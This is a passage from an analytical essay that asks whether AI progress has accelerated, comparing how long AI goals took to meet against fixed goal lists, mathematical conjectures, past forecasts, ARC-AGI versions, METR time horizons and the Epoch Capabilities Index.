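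Designers also respond to a jump by writing harder benchmarks, and including these later goals in a comparison can hide the jump. A proper test would start from a list fixed in advance and follow many goals that were already open when the jump came, including those that stayed open.

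## Tests on goals whose difficulty was fixed in advance

People may now pose easier goals than they used to, which would shorten the intervals. One way to control for this is to study goals that nobody could have fitted to recent AI, such as lists of AI goals written before 2012 and problems that mathematicians posed without thinking of computers. Forecasts made when a goal was posed also help, because they record how far off it looked at the time. So does a series of tests by one designer whose aim hasn't changed.

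### Lists written before 2012

In 1988 the computer scientist Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University used his presidential address to the AAAI, the main American society for AI research, to set the field a number of challenges. The text appeared that December as *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988). Reddy explicitly named six goals and meant them for the following thirty years, according to *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (Mani, 2021), which reviews each one. Reddy had already judged some of them himself in *Grand Challenges of AI* (Reddy, 2019), the slides of a lecture in Heidelberg.

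| Challenge of 1988 | Reddy, 2019 | Mani, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess machine that beats the world champion | settled, 1996 | completed, 1997 |
| Mathematical discovery | no verdict | minor discoveries only |
| Translating telephone | unfinished | mostly done |
| Accident-avoiding car | settled, 2005 | more than half done |
| Self-organising systems (learning from books and by watching) | textbook part settled, 2019 | moderate progress |
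| Self-replicating systems (a factory that builds itself from local materials) | unfinished | a little progress |

Reddy and Mani disagree most about the car goal. Reddy counts it as met because five vehicles finished DARPA's desert race in 2005, but Mani recalls that Reddy originally called for an 80 to 90% cut in the rate of road deaths. American road deaths per mile travelled fell by only 51% between 1988 and 2018, and Mani credits part of that fall to airbags, seat belts and less drink-driving. The goal was therefore still unmet by its original threshold when Reddy declared it met. Reddy made the translation goal harder, however. Mani thought phone apps had nearly met it, but Reddy now wanted speech translation between any two of the top 100 languages with less than 5% error.

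The verdict on the textbook goal is also generous. One of Reddy's original examples was a machine that reads a first-year physics textbook and answers questions on it, and another was a machine that assembles an appliance after watching a mechanic do it. In 2019 a system from the Allen Institute for AI scored over 90% on a New York science exam for thirteen-year-olds, counting only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

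Mani said the significant step in mathematical discovery would be a major result that mathematicians didn't know. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who selected the 68 problems of FrontierMath Erdős, ranks the disproof among the solutions that mark a turning point in AI's ability to do research. By that judgment, the result met Mani's goal.

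We can compare the yearly rates at which goals were met before and after the start of 2012 by dividing the number met in each period by its goal-years (one for each year that a goal was open). The result depends on whose verdicts we use on whether a goal was met.

| Verdicts used | Met before 2012 | Met since | Ratio of yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more generous verdict each time | 2 in 117 goal-years | 3 in 46 goal-years | 3.8 |
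| The same, but the car still open | 1 in 123 | 3 in 61 | 6.1 |
| Only challenges met in full | 1 in 123 | 1 in 74 | 1.7 |

The rate is higher after 2012 in every row, but with so few goals that could easily be luck. In the top row, systems met five goals, and the later period has 28% of the goal-years. If the rate had never changed, three or more of the five would have been met in the later period about 14% of the time. An exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from 0.4 to 46, so Reddy's list is compatible with both a halving of the rate and a fortyfold increase.

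A second dated list adds a few cases. The database researcher Jim Gray proposed a dozen research goals in *What Next?* (1999), his lecture for the 1998 Turing Award. He said a good goal should be simple to state, useful, and testable, with milestones along the way and no obvious route to success. Four of his goals concern machine intelligence: pass the Turing test, hear as well as a native speaker, speak as well as one, and see as well as a person.

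None of the four had been met by 2012, after about 50 goal-years. In 2016 Microsoft reported a system that transcribed recorded telephone calls with as few errors as professional transcribers, and in 2017 listeners rated Google's synthetic speech almost as natural as recordings of a professional speaker. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which. Gray asked that the judge mistake the machine for the person at least 30% of the time. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. (A chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old boy had fooled a third of its judges in 2014, so one could date the goal earlier.) It is harder to judge whether machines see as well as a person, so we can leave that goal open.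 Counted this way, systems have met three of Gray's goals in about 39 goal-years since 2012.

Adding these to the generous reading of Reddy's list gives two goals met in 168 goal-years before 2012 and six in 85 since. The yearly rate rose from 1.2% to 7.1%, a ratio of about 6, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 60. If the rate hadn't changed, six or more of the eight would fall in the later period only about 2% of the time. But the eight aren't independent, since a telephone that translates speech must first recognize it. If we count only the challenges met in full, and only the Turing test from Gray's list, the ratio drops to 2.6 and the interval again includes 1, or no change.

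A list written in 1988 can't have been adapted to deep learning, so these ratios can't result from designers choosing easier goals. However, every goal on the list was older after 2012, so we would expect some rise in the rate even without acceleration. Chess has the opposite effect, because it was already close to being achieved in 1988 and so gave the first period an easy success. Deep Thought, the program that Deep Blue's builders had written as students by 1989, already played at grandmaster level, according to Reddy.

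Mani also proposed new goals for the 2020s, including a nursing home where robots and smart devices provide about 90% of the care, a machine that successfully argues a case before a judge, and a machine that wins the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest several times. He wrote in 2021, before chatbots became popular, so his list could eventually be compared with Reddy's as a later cohort.

### Problems that mathematicians posed

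Mathematicians have posed conjectures for centuries, and a proof or counterexample settles one permanently, so conjectures provide a base rate for hard intellectual goals that doesn't depend on AI. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, took the conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. She then estimated the share still open at each age with the Kaplan-Meier method. The curve closely follows a constant yearly rate of resolution with a half-life of 117 years. If p is the yearly chance of resolution, then (1 − p)¹¹⁷ = ½, so p = 0.59%, or about one in 170.

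Bergal warns of several biases. The rate could be too high if people remember old conjectures better when they have been solved, and it could be too low if they remember especially hard ones better. The rate describes conjectures that became notable enough for an encyclopaedia, and the average open question in mathematics probably receives far less attention.

At that rate, one conjecture in a set of 68 would be resolved about every two and a half years, and a quarter of the set would be resolved in about 49 years. The 68 in FrontierMath Erdős are being resolved faster. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the budget of $300 a problem, and three more across all of Epoch AI's attempts, some of which had larger budgets.

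By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page for the set. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. So 25% of the set was solved within about three months of Bloom choosing it. At the historical rate for notable conjectures, that would have taken 49 years.

The comparison is crude because these problems may be easier than the conjectures in Bergal's sample. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 652 of the 1,217 problems in Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems were still unsolved. If the average problem had been open for about fifty years, that implies about 1.2% of the open problems were solved each year, roughly twice Bergal's figure. At that rate, solving a quarter of the 68 would take about 23 years. The rate for the 68 was presumably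 lower, because Bloom picked them as the most difficult and interesting of those still open.

The usual ways of explaining away short intervals don't work well here. Erdős couldn't have set these problems just beyond the frontier of current AI. Looser judging can't be responsible, at least for the solutions by Epoch's models, because a program checks every proof. The selection also made the list harder for AI, because by August 2026 enthusiasts and companies had been trying AI on Erdős problems for months, and the problems it solved most easily were no longer available.

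Success rates are harder to calculate for other AI solutions to open problems. Physics World describes an amateur mathematician who gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem that people had worked on for sixty years and got a solution that took an entirely different approach. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten further advances in mathematics, three of them on Erdős problems, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that such successes come without a list of what was tried. They also mention an earlier experiment with a known number of attempts, in which a formal proof-search agent tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems in one open library. It resolved nine statements covering seven problems, and unambiguously settled four of those problems.

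The seventeen solutions also suggest that AI's own rate rose during 2026. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre by August 2026. If the number was four of about 72, the rate over the eight months from January was about 0.7% a month. Seventeen of 68 in three months is about 9% a month, more than ten times as high. The comparison is uncertain because the seventeen may include solutions by people working without AI, and Bloom's earlier count may be too low if problems seem less difficult once a machine has solved them.

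A rate of 9% a month would compound to 68% over a year, but the remaining problems probably won't fall at that pace. Astra's repeated attempts show how unevenly difficulty was spread:

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
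| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 attempts | no solution |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. Two problems were well within the model's reach, and at least 56 were probably far beyond it at this price. Astra solved one problem in all six tries, which would be a one-in-ten-million event if every problem had the same 7% chance. Each new model or larger budget may bring another batch within reach, followed by a lull. The five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

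The official score of two also depends on the budget rule. Epoch ran Astra before OpenAI had published its prices, so it calculated spending using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts meant to stop at $300 therefore ran to $545 or more. Astra disproved problem 1 in the official run for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that solution when they learned the real cost.

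Problem 1, which dates from 1931, was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. Doubling each time gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this 95 years later by showing that it can be as small a fraction as one likes if the set is large enough.

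Astra's solution to problem 74 also contradicted what Erdős and his co-authors had suspected. Mathematicians may have spent decades trying to prove false statements, in which case the long intervals partly reflect misdirected effort. Bloom describes the argument for problem 74 as elementary, and he and Adamczewski had warned that some of the problems might have surprisingly simple solutions. A problem's age is therefore an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a machine.

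The benchmark understates what AI can do in two ways. First, a model must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result missing from Lean's library. Second, the benchmark gives no credit for partial progress, such as showing that a conjecture would imply a more famous one.

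Some of the 68 problems are also closely related. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of members have the same sum, and a single insight could conceivably settle all seven. Three others are rival answers to one question, so proving any of them would disprove the other two. The seventeen solutions may therefore amount to fewer than seventeen separate successes. The set also reflects the tastes of Erdős and Bloom, who favour number theory and combinatorics, so solving a quarter of it within three months doesn't mean that a quarter of the open problems in geometry or analysis would be solved as quickly.

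### Forecasts made when the goal was posed

Benchmark designers' surprise at how quickly systems met their goals is mixed evidence of a speed-up. Forecasts by other people provide a wider sample. If progress has outrun expectations, recent forecasts should have overestimated how long goals would take to meet.

The Turing test allows the best single comparison because two people forecast the same goal nearly half a century apart. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. In 1999 Gray thought computers were still far from passing and that nothing available was on track to pass within a decade, but he expected a machine to pass within fifty years. Counting to the 2025 experiment, the goal took 75 years from Turing's forecast, about 25 more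 than he expected, and 26 years from Gray's, well within his limit.

Other early forecasts were far too optimistic. In the 1957 talk where he gave chess ten years, Simon also predicted that within the same period a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. According to a 1960 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, a study group advising the US Air Force estimated that by about 1980 machines would do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance on their own. By 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of AI, was more careful and put the wait at between five and 500 years, a range so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong.

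Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues collected more systematic forecasts in 2016 by surveying 352 machine-learning researchers. They asked each researcher about a few of 32 milestones. The table compares some of the median answers, and forecasts by other groups, with the outcomes.

| Goal | Forecast made | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | 1957 | 10 years | 40 years |
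| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 4 years | about 3 years |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 6 years | more than 6 years |
| Write simple programs in the language Python | 2016 | 8 years | about 5 years |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 34 years | about 9 years |
| Score 50% on MATH, a set of contest problems | 2021 | 4 years | 1 year |
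| Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 8 to 13 years | about 3 years |

Researchers were too optimistic about the laundry, which needs a robot that can handle cloth, and far too pessimistic about mathematics. The last row comes from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which subject experts gave a median date of 2030 and forecasters with strong track records gave 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

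Dates like these are biased towards pessimism because the Putnam forecast falls due around 2050, so by 2026 the goal could only be open or met early. If forecasters are perfectly calibrated, the yearly chance of meeting a goal is constant, and the median wait they forecast for each of a large group of goals is 34 years, then systems will have met 18% of the goals after ten years, all of them before their median dates. Someone who listed only those goals would conclude that the forecasters had badly underestimated AI.

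A contest with a fixed closing date avoids this bias because all the forecasts are checked on the same date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts of what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June 2022.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
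| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Results beat the forecast on three of the four benchmarks, by a wide margin on the two language benchmarks. Resistance to altered images improved less than forecasters had expected. The direction of the error therefore depended on the kind of task, within the same contest and the same year. These four benchmarks are not enough to conclude that forecasters underestimate AI in general, partly because two of them tested language models just as those models were improving fastest.

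Traders on the prediction site Manifold have also put odds on a fixed list of mathematical goals. *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses the open problems listed on a Wikipedia page on 1 August 2025. In October 2025 traders gave AI an 18% chance of solving at least one before 2027. In April 2026 they gave it 29%, although less time was left.

At Bergal's rate of one chance in 170 a year, mathematicians would be expected to resolve an average of 0.76 of the 129 conjectures each year. The October 2025 odds correspond to AI solving about 0.17 a year, roughly a fifth of the human pace. The April odds correspond to about 0.5 a year, so the rate traders expected roughly tripled in six months. The Manifold market is thin, with 24 traders by April, and its odds are inconsistent in places. The April odds were 68% that AI would solve a conjecture before 2032 but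 only 66% that it would do so before 2033.

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous 1939 problem about polynomials, and said that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had helped to find it. If the conjecture was on the list and traders accept that an AI found the answer, the event happened within a period for which they had put its probability at 29%. One outcome can't show that this forecast was wrong, since events with that probability happen fairly often.

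Forecast errors measure progress relative to expectations, not relative to past progress. If forecasters in 2021 had expected AI to slow down, even steady progress would have surprised them. Early forecasters also knew much less than later ones about what made a task hard. The shift from optimism to pessimism is consistent with faster progress, but it may partly reflect lessons researchers drew from earlier disappointments.

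### One designer's series

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to be easy for people without special training and hard for machines. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The second version requires combining several rules, and the third replaces the grids with games that come without instructions. In each version, people could solve every task that ARC Prize kept for scoring.

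Because the aim stayed the same, the intervals between release and human-level performance should be easier to compare than those for unrelated benchmarks.

| Version | Released | Human-level score | First reached | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov. 2019 | 85% (prize target) | Dec. 2024 | 61 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60% (average tester) | by Feb. 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 48% (average tester, estimated) | by Sept. 2026 | 6 months |

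The different thresholds matter little for the first row, because no system before o3 had reached 60% on ARC-AGI-1 either. In the third row, the 48% is OpenAI's estimate from the public games, whereas Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness comes from games that ARC Prize withholds. The interval is for matching the average tester, and the stricter goal of saturating ARC-AGI-3 has not been met.

The interval has shrunk tenfold if the first one is counted from ARC-AGI-1's release, but few people worked on that test in its early years. The winner of a 2020 contest, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, solved about 20% of the tasks, and little happened until ARC Prize offered more than $1 million in June 2024. If the first interval is counted from that date, the three intervals are six, eleven and six months, so the downward trend depends on including the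 four and a half years before the prize.

Keeping the same aim across versions of a test doesn't fix its difficulty for machines either. ARC-AGI-2 removed tasks that a brute-force search could solve, and the best models scored close to zero when each new version started. People find the tasks easy each time, but each version targets whatever current systems can't do. A series built like this could produce short intervals indefinitely, at any steady speed of progress, as long as its designers kept finding new weaknesses that were about equally hard to overcome.

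Chollet has argued that general AI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. Finding such tasks has required larger changes of format, from single rules to combined rules to interactive games. On that view, whether a fourth version of ARC-AGI is possible matters more than the length of the intervals. Nobody will need a fourth version until ARC-AGI-3 saturates on the Standard harness.

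## How fast AI advances on a common scale

Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so none of them can show whether AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2019. Comparing those years requires a scale on which early and late systems both get a meaningful score. Speed measured on such a scale doesn't depend on how far ahead people set their goals, because an easy goal is met quickly but doesn't raise any system's score. METR measures ability by how long humans take to do the tasks a system can complete, and Epoch AI combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one index.

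### METR's time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled humans. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages their successful times to get each task's length, or estimates the length where it has no reliable timings. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

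The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the system works on it. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon is about two and a quarter hours, always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest.

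The result still depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR concluded that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

### The interval for a goal of a given length

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the interval for a goal follows from its length. Suppose the horizon is H when someone poses a goal of length L, and that it doubles every d months. After t months the horizon is H × 2^(t/d). Systems meet the goal when this equals L, so

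t = d × log₂(L/H).

The time to reach a goal is again its distance divided by the speed of progress, with distance counted in doublings. A goal that requires 16 times the current horizon is four doublings away, which takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 16 months if it doubles every four.

If progress is steadily exponential and designers always aim the same multiple ahead, the interval between posing and meeting a goal stays the same. At a doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows about 380-fold in five years, yet a goal set at 16 times the current horizon takes 28 months to meet whether it is posed at the start or the end of that period. Intervals shorten only if the doubling time falls or designers aim nearer. Aiming four times ahead instead of 16 halves the interval at any doubling time.

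A one-hour horizon would have looked like a distant goal in 2019, so it can be used to check the formula. GPT-2, released that year, had a horizon of about two seconds (0.04 minutes) in Epoch AI's copy of METR's estimates. One hour was 1,500 times the frontier horizon, or ten and a half doublings, which would take a little over six years at seven months each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, a little over five years after the November 2019 date that Epoch gives for GPT-2.

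Later goals that required the same multiple increase in task length took less time to meet. A goal set in February 2025 for AI to complete 16-hour tasks would have required 16 times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends, puts the longest horizon METR had measured by April 2026 at roughly 17 hours. Meeting the goal therefore took about 14 months, which implies a doubling time of three and a half months. The estimate is rough because METR flags measurements that long as unreliable.

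### Doubling times since 2019

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) adds that the trend may have sped up since 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the possible faster pace as a doubling every four months. METR's later estimates vary with the starting year and the set of tasks.

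| Trend measured from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks | Interval for a goal 16 times ahead, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 26 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 17 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 12 months |

These periods overlap, and the 2019 row uses the old estimates for the three earliest models. The 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days. METR published no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on the fewest models.

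Starting the trend in 2024 also makes the recent pace look faster. In Epoch's copy of the original estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and no model released by April 2024 passed 8.6 minutes. A trend that begins in 2024 leaves out most of this flat stretch but includes the faster growth that followed. METR had found that a constant doubling time fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than one that keeps falling.

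In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The doubling times in the table predate the correction, but they are unlikely to change much, since cutting the newest horizons by a fifth would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

A more serious limit is that METR has called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable since May 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Once a system completes most of the long tasks, few failures remain for estimating its horizon. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already very imprecise, at 320 minutes with a range from 170 to 729. That range spans about two doublings, or eight months of progress at the faster pace. So METR's measurements support a shorter doubling time in 2024 and 2025 but can't show whether it fell further in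 2026.

Other kinds of work may follow a similar curve from a different starting point. METR found exponential trends in other domains, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Systems also did worse on messier tasks, and when people judged the whole result rather than an automatic check scoring it. For a goal outside software, the formula needs the horizon for that kind of work, which may be far below the published one.

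### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index puts systems on a single scale although no benchmark covers them all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each system m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If D is 2 and α is 2, a system with ability 1.5 scores 27% and one with ability 2.5 scores 73%. The scores flatten near 0 and 100%, where even a large difference in ability barely shows.

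The method can compare systems that never took the same test. If GPT-4 and an older model both took an easy benchmark, and GPT-4 and a newer model both took a harder one, the results place all three models and both benchmarks on the same scale. A computer adjusts every C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's current index covers 264 models, none released before 2023, and 59 benchmarks.

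A benchmark's difficulty is therefore estimated from how systems score on it, not from how hard its designer meant it to be. Ho and colleagues found that benchmarks had become more difficult as models improved, so designers were at least setting harder goals. Ho and colleagues also warn that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few systems have yet scored well enough on them to locate the 50% point.

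The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and advises against reading anything into a single score or slope. A change in slope, however, does mean faster or slower progress.

On this scale the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then to December 2025. Epoch calls this a 90% acceleration (the exact ratio is 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1). The date of the change is uncertain too, and could fall between March 2023 and August 2024. Two joined lines fitted the 17 record-setting models better than a single line, but Epoch didn't compare them with a smooth exponential curve.

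Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds a steady, linear rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year over the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 over the next ten months, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

The index agrees closely with METR's horizon. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a gain of 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling every seven months, and 15.5 points a year to one every four months. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon. But the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because METR's horizon is now one of the index's 59 inputs.

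### A lull and a jump

Epoch's figure of 8.3 points a year is an average of a fast rise and a lull. In the data Epoch used for the comparison, the record rose from 110 in January 2022 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 14 points a year. By April 2024 it had gained only another 1.5 points. On these figures, the pace since 2024 is much the same as the pace before GPT-4, and the contrast comes from the lull in between. Epoch warns that its scores for models released before 2023 are very uncertain (the range for the 110 runs from 94 to 127), so the early rise may be partly noise. Even so, this pattern is a reason not to treat the ratio of 1.85 as a lasting change in the speed of AI progress.

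Reasoning models also brought a one-off jump. When o1-mini came out, Epoch's straight trend line for reasoning models was 4.6 points above its line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch gives for non-reasoning models. A jump shortens the wait for goals that are already open, as GPQA and ARC-AGI-1 were. Designers of later goals can aim beyond the jump, so only the faster yearly progress of reasoning models shortens the wait for those.

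Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested for acceleration by checking how well several curves fitted to past data predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

All these speeds come from the index's original method. On 4 November 2026, Epoch replaced it with a Bayesian model, which gives each score a range of plausible values, according to Epoch AI's publication list, *Our latest work*. Epoch says it made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The change therefore most directly affects ranges such as 1.3 to 3.1, but it could also move the slopes, and forecasters shouldn't combine a rate from the old scores with scores from the new ones. Ordinary refits have moved individual scores by about a point, as with Gemini 3 Pro between the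 December 2025 and September 2026 analyses.

### How much of the shortening is speed

If goals are set a fixed distance ahead, progress that is 1.85 times as fast shortens the time needed to meet them by 46%. Epoch's range of 1.3 to 3.1 times gives a reduction of 23% to 68%. The fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four gives 43%.

The index can also show roughly how far the frontier advanced while a goal was open and how long that advance would have taken at the earlier speed.

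| Goal | Index when posed | Index when met | Gain | Actual interval | Interval at 8.3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, expert score | 126.2 | 136.6 | 10 points | 10 months | 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-2, average tester | 142.7 | 156.2 | 14 points | 11 months | 20 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 95% | 147.5 | about 165 (from Epoch's trend line) | 18 points | 14 months | 26 months |

Without the speed-up, each of these intervals would have been five months to a year longer. The frontier also moved further during each interval than during the one before, so these three goals don't suggest that designers have been setting goals progressively closer to the frontier. The comparison assumes that systems met each goal through general progress, which is doubtful for a specialised test like ARC-AGI-2. It also includes only goals that systems met.

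The 1.85-fold speed-up could explain only part of the nearly sevenfold fall in the median interval for the twenty goals, leaving a factor of between three and four. Faster progress between 2012 and 2022, a period the index doesn't cover, could account for some of that. The rest would have to come from the choice of goals, the greater effort put into them, and slow goals that are still open.

Any shortening within 2025 and 2026 is even harder to attribute to faster progress, because the index rose at a constant rate through both years. Systems matched the average human tester on ARC-AGI-2 after eleven months and on ARC-AGI-3 after about six. The frontier gained about 14 points on the index during the first interval and, going by Epoch's trend line, about seven during the second. Either ARC-AGI-3 was closer to what systems could already do when ARC Prize released it, or systems improved much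 faster at interactive games than at other things. Such a gain could easily fail to show up in the index, which averages over many tasks and doesn't include ARC-AGI-3.

Progress may have sped up again since the September data. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Globaia also reports that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal. Its account is second-hand and covers one company.

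AI may not meet practical goals as quickly as the index rises. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the two that led the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts has also measured speed by timing how long machines took to get from beginner level to the level of the best people. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimated about four decades for chess, ending with Kasparov's defeat, and about two for backgammon. AI Impacts later estimated about 50 years for chess (counting until programs were rated above every human player), over 30 for Go, about 20 for StarCraft and three for classifying ImageNet photographs.

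The longest crossing on the list began in the 1950s and the shortest took place in the first years of deep learning, but the tasks differ as much as the dates, so the list may not show a speed-up. Sorting photographs into categories is a narrow perceptual task, and Grace noted in 2015 that the clearest cases of machines crossing the range in years rather than decades were easy or narrow tasks: arithmetic, simple board games and narrow perceptual tasks.

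Chess programs took as long as they did to cross the human range largely because the range is so wide. Grace roughly estimates that human players span about 2,000 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, and that doubling a program's hardware adds 30 to 60 points. With hardware gains alone, a program would have needed 33 to 67 doublings to go from the bottom to the top, which would take 50 to 100 years at one doubling every eighteen months. Programs took less time than that, so better programming must have supplied part of the gain.

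Grace inferred that general AI would also take some time to go from doing minimum-wage work to doing AI research, because many narrow skills improving slowly wouldn't add up to a sudden change. But she also estimated, very roughly, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points, so a machine that worked more like a brain might cross the range much faster than a chess program.

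Go is the closest to a single task observed both before and after 2012. Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill, and most of that crossing took place before 2012, with programs that didn't use deep learning. In January 2015 Grace described Go programs as not yet superhuman but getting close, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol fourteen months later. Deep learning may have made the last part of the crossing considerably faster, but by her account that part was small.

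## Whether the yearly rate is constant or changing

Forecasters who accept that AI systems now meet goals faster often conclude that the base rate for a new goal should rise with time. Written out, the argument is:

1. The intervals between posing and meeting AI goals have fallen.
2. The fall is not an artefact of how people choose and count goals.
3. The rate at which systems met past goals is a guide to the rate for the next one.
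4. So the base rate for a new goal should vary with time.

The weak point of premise 1 is that most of the fall comes from three board games. Without chess, checkers and Go, the earlier and later goals in the list of twenty have nearly the same yearly rate. The best reply uses the lists of goals that Reddy and Gray each fixed in advance. The rate on those lists rose about sixfold after 2012, but systems have met only eight of the goals, so the true factor could be as low as 1.1.

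One objection to premise 2 is that intervals can shrink while progress keeps a constant speed, if people set goals nearer to the frontier. Data on intervals can't distinguish a steady speed-up in progress from a steady shift toward nearer goals. Epoch AI's index measures speed in a way that doesn't depend on when goals were posed, and it shows the frontier rising 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 as before. That supports the premise, but only for part of the fall in intervals.

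Premise 3 raises the question of which past goals to use. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Open Philanthropy's forecast of general AI, drew on four classes of past achievement. Mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he considered them the least informative about general AI. He thought the most informative class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. For that class he had only a list of eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and his estimates of the starting yearly chance ranged from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50.

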